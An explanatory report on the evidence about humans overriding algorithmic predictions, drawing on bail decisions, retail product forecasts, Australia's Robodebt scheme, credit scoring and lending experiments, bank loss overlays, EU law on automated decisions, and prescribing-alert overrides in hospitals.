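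The better and weaker judges differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm ignored. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that included such details as homelessness, a full description of the charge and a court officer's warning of a threat to a victim. The researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered helped, while the weaker judges did worse than the model trained on their group.

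Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They gave too little weight to warning signs that did predict misconduct. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

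These judges resemble the clinician who overrode the formula because of an interpretation of Jones's personality. They had more information than the algorithm but couldn't tell which of it mattered. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to race when setting money bail, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

Letting only the better judges override would be hard, because an average of about 610 cases per judge, over almost three and a half years, was too few to identify reliably how good each judge was. Skill did persist, since a judge's record in the first half of the period predicted their record in the second half well (a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for chance). Training all judges to consider the facts that the better ones use may be more practical, but the study did not test this.

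Judges also override predictions for reasons other than information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes research on bail in Kentucky in which adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance by providing someone else to blame.

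Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so public scrutiny lowered the override rate without noticeably improving the remaining overrides.

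### Merchants who kept products the software wanted to drop

A company can avoid the selective-labels problem by randomly deciding which overrides take effect. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha did this with an American car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged weak sellers for removal. Its merchants rejected more than half of the flags and kept those parts on the shelves.

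George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, in which a retailer followed its merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others. The researchers chose the stores at random, so they could compare keeping a product with removing it instead of guessing what would have happened under the other decision.

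Overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% on average but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

The software had little sales history for a new part, but merchants could ask its manufacturer. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore learn how often a part fails before independent shops sell many. Interviewees told the researchers that merchants and suppliers discuss failure rates all the time. That makes the explanation plausible, but the experiment didn't compare merchants who had these discussions with those who hadn't.

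The pattern also fits the theory of Chen and colleagues, in which human input loses value as an algorithm gathers data. The forecast for a ten-year-old part can draw on ten years of sales, so a merchant who overrules it would have less to add.

Unlike the court, the retailer can tell in advance where overrides are likely to help. It could allow them only for new products, which would keep the gain, avoid most of the loss and save the merchants' time. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest that merchants could choose which products the company sells and leave the choice of stores to the software.

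Merchants could also pass on what they know before the software makes its forecast. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a spare-parts chain on letting merchants override the data that go into a forecast. Chen and colleagues describe a related idea from hospitals. When software predicts how long an operation will take, people can supply an adjustment for information the software lacks, and the software uses it as another input. Both methods keep people's extra information without giving them the final decision in every case.

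### Robodebt: removing the check to raise the volume

Australia's Department of Human Services took people out of most decisions about whether welfare recipients owed it money. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and moved fully online in September 2016. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined how it went wrong. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the inquiry's overview.

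Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had records only of what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. If a recipient didn't respond to a letter, or confirmed the employer's total, the software estimated each fortnight's income by dividing that total evenly across the period.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software averages this to $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculates that the government overpaid her. A former student describes the same mistake in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The student had worked full time for six months, then stopped to study and claim a student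 allowance. The article adds that about 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods in 2014, so the department had good reason to expect such errors.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and welfare records only prompted a review. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, for earnings up to about five years old, even though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the online system.

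Officers had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each tax year. The scheme set out to process 866,857 for its first three years, or about 289,000 for each, which is about 14 times as many. Popular accounts often describe an increase from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week, which would be 52 times as many. Both figures appear in the inquiry's overview, but this comparison is less fair because the first is a count of files that officers reviewed and the second is a count of notifications that the department sent.

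The additional cases were also less likely to involve real debts. Officers had picked the files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment, and the inquiry thought these had probably already yielded most of the money. The department added weaker cases and removed the check that had separated real debts from false ones.

Recipients knew when they had worked, but many never got a chance to tell the department. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. Some had moved since claiming benefits, and others didn't understand that confirming an annual total would lead the software to average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system. *Accountability and justice*, a report from an earlier inquiry, put the eventual total at $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against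 about 433,000 people.

The error persisted for years after people pointed it out. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging income might not comply with the law, and by January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting false debts. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the government kept the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. That was more than three years after the full launch and nearly five after the first pilots.

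IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Officers with access to employers' records would surely have stopped many false debts, but they couldn't have kept up with the new volume. If each review had taken two hours, 20,000 notifications a week would have required about 1,300 officers.

Because the fault was common, a much smaller check could have exposed it. If half of the averaged debts were wrong, comparing five of them with real payslips would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one error. The department launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilot. Once the errors were public, ministers and senior officials had the authority to stop the scheme and enough information to justify doing so, but they defended it. Robodebt is therefore better evidence for early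 testing and an independent power to stop a system than for reviewing every case. The inquiry recommended giving people a clear way to seek review, publishing the rules behind automated decisions, and having a body monitor and audit those decisions.

### Whether someone knew what the system didn't

In all four settings, somebody held relevant information that the system lacked, but overrides helped reliably in only some of them.

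| Setting | Missing information | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-protection hotline | The call, and the true values of records read as zero | Call workers | They made up for many scores that were too low, and for fewer that were too high |
| Bail | Details of the charge, threats, mental health | Judges | About 10% beat the algorithm |
| Car parts | Suppliers' knowledge of early demand | Merchants | Overrides raised profit on new products and lowered it on others |
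| Robodebt | Which fortnights a person had worked | Recipients and employers | The department stopped seeking it before raising a debt |

The bail judges' decisions show that extra information isn't enough to make an override safe. A payslip proves what someone earned in a fortnight, and a family's true record corrects a value wrongly recorded as zero. A defendant's missing phone number proves very little, yet many judges acted on it. Of Meehl's four conditions for a safe override, the one that best distinguishes these cases is that long experience has shown what the fact means. Bail judges seldom get such experience, because they never see how the people they detain would have behaved if released.

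The four studies also differ in the strength of their evidence. The retail result comes from a randomised experiment, and the bail result from near-random assignment plus an extrapolation. The hotline result is observational, and Robodebt is a single failure reconstructed by an inquiry. The hotline case most closely resembles an unforeseen failure, but its budget already covered the time for human judgement. The Australian department would have had to pay separately for staff to telephone people or ask their employers, and its savings depended on not doing so.

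## Overrides in credit, from field experiments and lending records

When staff approve an applicant the software would have refused, the lender sees whether that person repays, so researchers can use lending records to test this kind of override directly. The records don't show how refused applicants would have repaid. Several lenders have also let researchers run experiments.

### Scorecards, cut-offs and the two directions of override

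A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income, existing debts and missed payments, then adds them up. Lenders often scale the total so that adding a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose ten applicants repay for every one who defaults at 600 points, and each extra 20 points doubles those odds. If the lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $10,000 on a default, it breaks even at odds of 20 to one. It therefore sets its cut-off, the lowest score it accepts, at 620.

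| Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default | Scorecard's answer | Evidence needed to override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 5 to 1 | 16.7% | Refuse | A fact 4 times as common among those who repay |
| 600 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | Refuse | A fact 2 times as common among those who repay |
| 620 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | Approve (cut-off) | Any fact that points to default |
| 640 | 40 to 1 | 2.4% | Approve | A fact 2 times as common among those who default |
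| 660 | 80 to 1 | 1.2% | Approve | A fact 4 times as common among those who default |

The last column compares people with the same score. A signed contract for a much better-paid job might justify approving someone with a score of 600, but a good impression in an interview probably wouldn't.

Refusing an applicant who passes the cut-off is a high-side override, and approving one who fails it is a low-side override. Lenders usually make staff record a reason for each override, then track how often overrides occur and how the low-side loans perform. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 applicants pass. Staff refuse 300 of them and approve 200 of the 4,000 who fail, so both override rates are 5%. At the profit and loss above, the 200 low-side loans make money if nine or fewer default and lose money otherwise.

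One year's result could easily mislead the lender. If these borrowers' true default risk were the break-even 4.8%, the number of defaults could still range from about four to 15 by chance. The lender has no repayment records for the 300 high-side refusals because those loans were never made, which is the selective labels problem. It could learn about these applicants by granting a few of the loans at random, much as the car parts retailer ignored its merchants' overrides in randomly chosen stores.

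Overrides also create a risk of discrimination. A scorecard treats applicants with the same score alike, although the data behind it may still put some groups at a disadvantage. If staff approve 8% of white applicants who fail the scorecard and 4% of Black applicants with the same scores, they have treated similar applicants differently by race, which US law forbids in lending. The difference will be visible in the lender's records. The fair-lending examination procedures that US bank regulators issued in 2009 list a relatively high rate of score overrides as a risk factor, so examiners have reason to check who benefits from them.

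Less discretion may therefore make lending fairer, but how staff use their discretion seems to matter as much as the amount they have. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which automated lending reduced discrimination. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

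### Giving lenders a slider

The most direct experiment on overrides in credit involved companies that let business customers pay later for goods. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, which gives these companies a score and a recommended credit line for each customer. A neural network predicts whether the customer will pay on time, and the software uses that prediction to calculate the credit line. Many of the companies' credit staff needed Credit2B's report to get a loan approved, which limited how far they could depart from it.

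Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 428 lenders to two groups. From 30 November 2018, lenders in one group saw a slider on each customer's page, set to the recommended credit line. An email told them to move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. The other group saw only the recommendation. The researchers then compared how lending and repayment changed in the two groups up to February 2019.

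Lenders with the slider increased their deviation from the model by 18% more than the control group did. They shifted credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases. Yet late payment fell by 13% more than in the control group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. If lenders had simply taken more risk, late payment should have risen.

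The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. This suggests the model already captured much of what a lender could learn about a visible business. A supplier who talks to an obscure customer every week may have information that the model lacks, such as a large order on the way.

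Discretion made repayment worse where several lenders competed for the same customer. Those lenders may have known they were taking a risk. Sales orders grew by 68% more in the group with the slider, and a supplier might accept some late payments in return for more sales. Such an override looks like an error if it is judged only by late payment, because the person has a different goal from the one the predictor was built for. But the sales effect is surprisingly large for such a short period, and the data don't link orders to particular credit decisions.

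The repayment results cover only two months, and "default" mostly means a bill up to 30 days overdue. The system didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They also didn't preregister the customer groups they would compare, although a separate statistical search picked out similar ones. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The random assignment makes the overall gain credible, but the finding about obscure companies needs to be replicated.

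The experiment shows the value of making overrides easier for people who already had some freedom to make them. Before the slider existed, both groups' loans already differed from the recommended amount by about half on average, so the experiment did not compare people with pure automation.

The slider kept most of the benefit of scale because lenders chose which customers to use it for. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers. Reviewing each one for five minutes a month would take 583 hours, the work of more than four full-time reviewers, whereas moving the slider for a few dozen customers the lender knows well takes an afternoon.

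### Giving a score to people who already decide

A bank can also leave the lending decision to people and give them a score to consider. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes a randomised trial with a bank that lends to small businesses. The bank's credit committees relied heavily on soft information, knowledge that is hard to enter on a form, such as how well an owner seems to run a shop. The trial varied whether a committee received a credit score with the application.

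When committees had scores, they settled more cases themselves and passed fewer to managers, and lending became more profitable. According to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action (2014), the committees resolved more of the difficult applications in particular. The score only summarized information the bank already had, but it saved the time of the bank's most senior reviewers, which is often the scarcest.

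Committee members also worked harder when they merely expected a score, perhaps because they didn't want a careless judgement exposed. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores gave members a stronger incentive to use what they knew. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, people who decided before seeing the advice still switched from right answers to wrong ones. The loan committees had their own knowledge of the applicants, and the scores they received weren't deliberately wrong.

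According to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), people made all the decisions at a Chinese small-business lender from 2016 to 2020, software made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them after seeing the software's recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, looked at what the officers added to the recommendations rather than comparing profits between periods, which would mix the effect of the method with changes in the economy. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

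### Car loans decided by people or by software

Conflicts of interest help explain the strongest evidence against human lending decisions. Jansen and colleagues studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter, with equal chances. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced roughly 140,000 loans.

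| | Software compared with people |
|---|---|
| Profit on each loan | 2.7 percentage points higher, or 10.2% |
| Chance of default | 1.6 percentage points lower, or 6.8% |
| Interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

Borrowers paid for part of the extra profit through the higher interest rate. But the software's loans also defaulted less, even though a higher rate should, if anything, make default more likely.

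The gap was widest just below one of the lender's limits. For risky borrowers, a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate. Lenders compete for each loan a dealer offers, and an underwriter can offer a better price just under the limit to win the loan. Human underwriters approved an unusually large number of loans there, at lower rates and to riskier borrowers. After three years, the software's loans in that band had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans, which implies roughly 13% against 21%.

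The later journal version, *Rise of the Machines*, reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but human results declined on riskier and more complex ones. A form leaves out more in a complex case, but an underwriter at a distant lender sees only the dealer's paperwork, not the customer. The complex case therefore gives the underwriter more figures to weigh, but not necessarily any extra facts.

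This experiment replaced people with software and didn't let either correct the other, so it doesn't show whether an underwriter who saw the software's answer would have improved it. It does show what the lender would give up by returning every decision to its underwriters. Unlike these underwriters, the suppliers with sliders dealt with their customers directly and chose which cases to change, and both differences favour an override.

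### Changing the inputs to get a pass

If a lender bans low-side overrides, its staff may still find a way to approve the loans. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost 250,000 consumer loan applications. The software calculated ratings only from hard information, meaning facts that an officer enters as figures, such as income. Officers had no discretion over the result, but their pay depended on how much they lent.

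Suppose an applicant scores 610 where the cut-off is 620. The officer can lower the figure for living expenses and run the calculation again. Each run is called a trial. An extra trial corrects the data if the officer enters a true figure that the applicant had forgotten, but it is a hidden override if the officer is guessing at figures until the applicant passes.

To test which was happening, Berg and colleagues compared applications that first scored just below the cut-off with those just above it, which should otherwise differ very little. They also looked at what happened when the bank changed the cut-off. Officers ran more trials for applicants who had narrowly failed, and the scores at which they did this changed when the cut-off did. Loans with more trials were more likely to default. Honest corrections should have made the ratings more accurate, so extra trials shouldn't have predicted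 default.

A bank that tracked only its override rate would have found nothing wrong, because its records showed each of these loans as a pass. The manipulation also damages the next scorecard, which the bank builds from the same records. Storing every trial instead of only the final one takes almost no staff time and would let auditors find officers who repeatedly edit figures near the cut-off. Ending volume-based pay for officers would also help.

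Letting staff override predictions officially might be safer than a ban they evade, because the lender can see and test what people do openly. Changing an input can also correct a misleading record, as it could have for the Arkansas amputee. Whether such a change is a good override or fraud depends only on the facts about the person.

### Car lenders when the pandemic began

The car-loan experiment took place in a fairly stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines what happened after Covid-19 arrived, using US records that show whether software or a person underwrote each loan. In a typical system, the software approves clean applications, rejects the riskiest and sends the rest to an analyst. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation, but can phone the dealer about a doubtful figure.

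Two lenders, Nissan and Volkswagen, used software to decide applications much more often above certain credit scores. At Nissan, the share of automated decisions jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are similar, so comparing their default rates can show the effect of automation. Khoei found no difference for loans made before the pandemic, but estimated that automated loans made afterwards were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

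That estimate looks too large to take literally, since only 2.7% of all the loans near the thresholds defaulted within three years. In her main calculations, crossing a threshold raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 percentage points. The method scales up the small difference in defaults at the thresholds, probably closer to one percentage point, to estimate the effect of automating every loan. A small error in measuring that difference would therefore change the estimate greatly.

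A second comparison gives more believable numbers. Some lenders, including Ford Credit and Capital One, automated nearly all their decisions, while others, such as Toyota and Ally, used both software and human judgment. After the pandemic began, the three-year default rate rose 2.6 percentage points more at the automated lenders. The gap was larger among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. But the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways that affected defaults during the pandemic, such as how they treated borrowers who fell behind.

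Analysts granted smaller loans over shorter periods than software did, which may be how they helped. Khoei thinks they realised that government support had temporarily raised many credit scores and that workers in some industries would soon lose their jobs, though the records don't include the analysts' reasons. Interest rates also rose on automated loans relative to the others, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. The gap later narrowed, probably as lenders updated their models with new data.

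Lenders that used both automation and analysts moved some work to analysts, but the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Analysts were already busy, and a lender can't train new ones in a few weeks. Analysts therefore had the least spare time for overrides when overrides were most valuable. Fully automated lenders had no analysts to turn to.

Khoei describes research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz on online lenders to small businesses in March 2020. The lenders hardly changed their terms although the economy had changed, and as their models became unreliable, they reduced or stopped lending. Overriding the whole system this way took very little time and avoided bad loans, but the lenders also turned away sound businesses when many of them needed money.

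Khoei's job-market paper hasn't been peer reviewed, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised trial. The two are compatible, because software can be better than people in ordinary years and worse for a while after a shock. An institution deciding how many analysts to keep has to weigh their cost in ordinary years against the losses it could suffer without them in a rare bad year.

### Expert adjustments to whole portfolios

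Banks also use predictive models after making a loan. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, banks must set money aside for the losses they expect, and most use statistical models to estimate those losses. The models are based on how defaults moved with the economy in the past. During the pandemic, governments closed businesses and supported borrowers at the same time, a combination that the models' data didn't contain.

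Many banks responded with overlays, which are adjustments that experts make after the model has run. If a model predicts a €10 million loss on hotel loans, for instance, experts might add €5 million because hotels are shut. An overlay is a system-level override because one decision changes the estimate for every loan in the group. If ten experts each spent an eight-hour day on an overlay for 100,000 loans, the work would take 80 hours, while a five-minute review of each loan would take more than 8,300. But the same adjustment would apply to a hotel with full reserves and one about to close.

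Banks continued to use overlays after the pandemic. The European Central Bank's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) compared 51 banks under its supervision in two surveys a year apart. Overlays accounted for about a quarter of the money set aside against performing loans (those that borrowers are still repaying), and that share showed no clear decline. By then, banks were using overlays for risks such as war, energy shortages and climate change.

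The ECB prefers an overlay to forcing a new risk into a model with too little data, and it regards ignoring the risk as the worst choice. Depending on the risk, between 2% and 30% of the banks ignored it or declared it unimportant without proper analysis. Others relied on older models that could reflect a new risk only through its effect on the whole economy. The ECB points out that a trade war could bankrupt exporters without reducing national output, and such a model would miss those bankruptcies. McCaul and Walter had already warned banks about this in *Overlays and in-model adjustments* (2023).

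The review also found evidence that some overlays were arbitrary. Banks varied widely in how much they used them, partly because some relied on purely subjective estimates. The amounts banks added through overlays were correlated with their profits before those deductions, while the amounts from the models were not. A bank can make its profits look steadier by setting aside too much in a good year and releasing the money in a bad one. The correlation doesn't prove that any particular bank did this, since banks with riskier loans may earn more and also face more of the risks that models miss. But it does mean a supervisor can't assume that an expert's adjustment is a neutral forecast.

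The European Banking Authority and the Bank of England shared the concern and criticised the use of overlays in late 2023, according to *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* in the trade publication Risk.net. More recent evidence comes from consultancies, which sell advice on the subject. Zanders found that most of the banks it compared reduced their overlays in 2024. But d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) reports that some European banks still have adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, which leaves plenty of room to manage earnings.

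Adjusting a specific assumption is easier to check than adding a lump sum, and Zanders says the ECB prefers it. If a bank doubles the default rate it assumes for hotels, anyone can later compare that rate with the actual defaults. Meehl's test for clinicians could also work here, with actual losses as the outcome. But the experts would have few chances to learn, because the next shock may be very different from the last.

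### How much time automated lending saves

The other side of the trade-off is speed. Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, found that American lenders with fully online applications processed mortgages about 20% faster than other lenders, after allowing for differences in the loans and borrowers. The online lenders didn't have higher default rates. A 20% saving would cut a 50-day wait to 40 days, so much of the delay remains even with an online lender.

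Smaller loans allow more automation. The online lender Upstart earlier claimed to fully automate more than 75% of its loans, and its quarterly results for 2025 put the share at just over 90%. If each loan that isn't fully automated takes five minutes of a person's time, going from 75% to 90% would cut the work on a million loans from about 13 full-time reviewers to about five. Both percentages are Upstart's own and count loans made rather than applications received, so an applicant who gives up when asked for more documents doesn't lower them.

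Other lenders rely more on human underwriters. In Khoei's data, Nissan still underwrote more than half of its car loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank underwrote all of its car loans that way. The data also show little change in automation across the market between 2018 and 2022. Speed matters to a dealer with a customer waiting, but some lenders evidently think human judgment is worth the delay.

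### When a score counts as the decision

European law makes it harder for a lender to claim that a person made a decision that was really based on a score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in case C-634/21 to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores.

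A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court handling the case noted that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores.

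The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender making the final decision couldn't explain the score and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so. Such automated decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person generally has safeguards such as the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

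Under the ruling, what matters is the score's effect in practice, so letting loan officers override it doesn't settle whether the rule applies. A lender whose officers refuse nearly everyone with a low score may be drawing strongly on it, even if they read each file. But the officers may follow the score because it is usually right. A lender could try to avoid the rule by telling staff to override the score more often, but this would help applicants only if the staff knew which scores were wrong.

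Who carries out the human review also matters. A reviewer at the scoring company can find a debt recorded against the wrong person, and correcting it would help the applicant with every lender that uses the score. But that reviewer has never met the applicant and may not know about a new job or an illness that caused missed payments. The applicant can supply those facts, and the lender's staff are often better placed to check them.

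## Overridden alerts and rapid reviews in health care

Doctors override most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them, but patients' lawyers say that doctors working for some American health insurers almost never override software that recommends refusing to pay. Both groups of doctors receive far more automated outputs than they could examine carefully.

### How a prescribing alert fires

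Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston teaching hospitals. The alerts concern drugs that can harm people with weak kidneys. The software infers who those people are:

1. It takes the patient's age, weight and latest blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove.
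2. It estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine. For a man, the formula is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre.
3. If the result is below 50 millilitres a minute, it treats the patient as having poor kidney function.
4. When a clinician prescribes a listed drug for that patient, it changes the suggested dose or frequency, or offers a different drug.

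A small change between two blood tests can determine whether a doctor sees an alert. For example, a 75-year-old man who weighs 70 kg has an estimated clearance of 49 when his creatinine level is 1.3, which can trigger an alert, but an estimate of 53 when the level is 1.2, which can't.

The doctor overrides the alert by keeping the prescription and choosing a reason from a menu, such as "patient has tolerated this drug in the past". To judge these overrides later, Cho and colleagues had six clinicians agree on criteria. Reviewers then checked each patient's record to see whether kidney function had been stable for six months, whether the notes supported the doctor's reason, and whether the doctor had tried a substitute. The reviewers' agreement had a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

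An override is appropriate when the doctor rejects an alert that was wrong for that patient, and an inappropriate one is a false override. But this method compares the doctor's decision with guidelines, so it doesn't show whether the patient was harmed.

### What 23 studies found

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers thought appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

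| Reason for the alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Patient's age (older people) | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

The full range is wider, because the review also lists a study in which only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate. Because the share of appropriate overrides varies so much, a hospital can't tell from its override rate whether its doctors are ignoring good advice. Allergy alerts have high override rates in many hospitals, but reviewers agreed with most of those overrides, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely.

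### Poor alerts, poor attention or both

A high override rate can come from bad alerts or from inattentive doctors. If 90% of alerts are wrong and doctors override exactly those, the override rate is 90% and only the alerts need to change. If only 10% are wrong and doctors dismiss 90% of alerts without reading them, the override rate is also 90%, but patients lose most of the protection the alerts could give.

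The Boston record looks more like the second case. Clinicians overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts over three years. Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate. If those 289 were typical, clinicians made about 2,270 inappropriate overrides and accepted 899 alerts. Even if every accepted alert was correct, clinicians would have overridden about 72% of the correct alerts.

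Alert fatigue may explain part of this. Only about one in 48 medication alerts at these practices was a kidney alert. Prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70%. But the prescribers with more alerts may have had more patients renewing a drug they already tolerated. Reviewers approved 36% of overrides on renewals and 5% of those on new prescriptions.

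The standard for metformin, a diabetes medicine, has also changed since the study, so some overrides that failed the review would probably pass today. Metformin accounted for nearly half of the overrides in the study's breakdown by drug, and the reviewers used a clearance of 50 as its threshold. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its warnings so that many people with moderately reduced kidney function could take the drug.

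Data from an emergency department in Seoul look more like the first case. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts, which appeared as text beside the order and needed no reply. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant.

| | Doctor overrode it | Doctor followed it | Reviewers couldn't judge the response |
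|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

These doctors overrode at least 96% of the wrong alerts, a far higher rate than in the laboratory experiments, and reviewers approved of 92.4% of their responses. But they overrode 15 of the 28 alerts they should have followed, a false-override rate of 54%. The alerts led to 13 good changes and eight bad ones. Most of the problem was the quality of the alerts, but attention was also a problem, which is not apparent from the overall approval rate of 92.4%.

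The sample exaggerates how bad the alerts were, because Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant (kappa 0.47) and less about the doctors' responses (0.28). With only 28 relevant alerts, the false-override rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 72%.

Software logs can undercount overrides. The software's log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but doctors had often cancelled the order and then entered it again within 48 hours. The reviewers therefore reclassified at least 155 of the 182 as overrides.

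The two sites need different remedies. The Boston practices had already switched off alerts for mild kidney problems, and 40 of their prescribers set off almost half of the kidney alerts, so someone could talk to those 40. In Seoul, fixed rules produced alerts regardless of the patient's condition. A system-level override that removed the useless rules would help more there than asking doctors to concentrate.

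### When reasons and warnings become routine

According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), software at two Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts in 31 months, and staff overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several such alerts. If dismissing an alert takes five seconds, dismissing them all would take about 6,200 hours of clinical time.

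Doctors were supposed to give a reason for each override. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides, and the most common choice for the rest was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Of the 13,461 reasons that people typed, 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Written reasons, suggested earlier as a way to find overrides with a common cause, produce almost no usable information at this volume.

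Reviewers judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones were concentrated in allergy alerts, which made up less than 1% of the total. Only 62% of overrides were judged appropriate for ordinary allergy alerts, and 43% for alerts about newly recorded allergies. Allergy alerts can be among the most dangerous to ignore, and the doctors saw them among millions of messages about duplicates.

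Studies published since 2025 suggest that override rates should be interpreted with caution. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. But in 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They were mostly postponing a decision, though the data don't show how many followed through.

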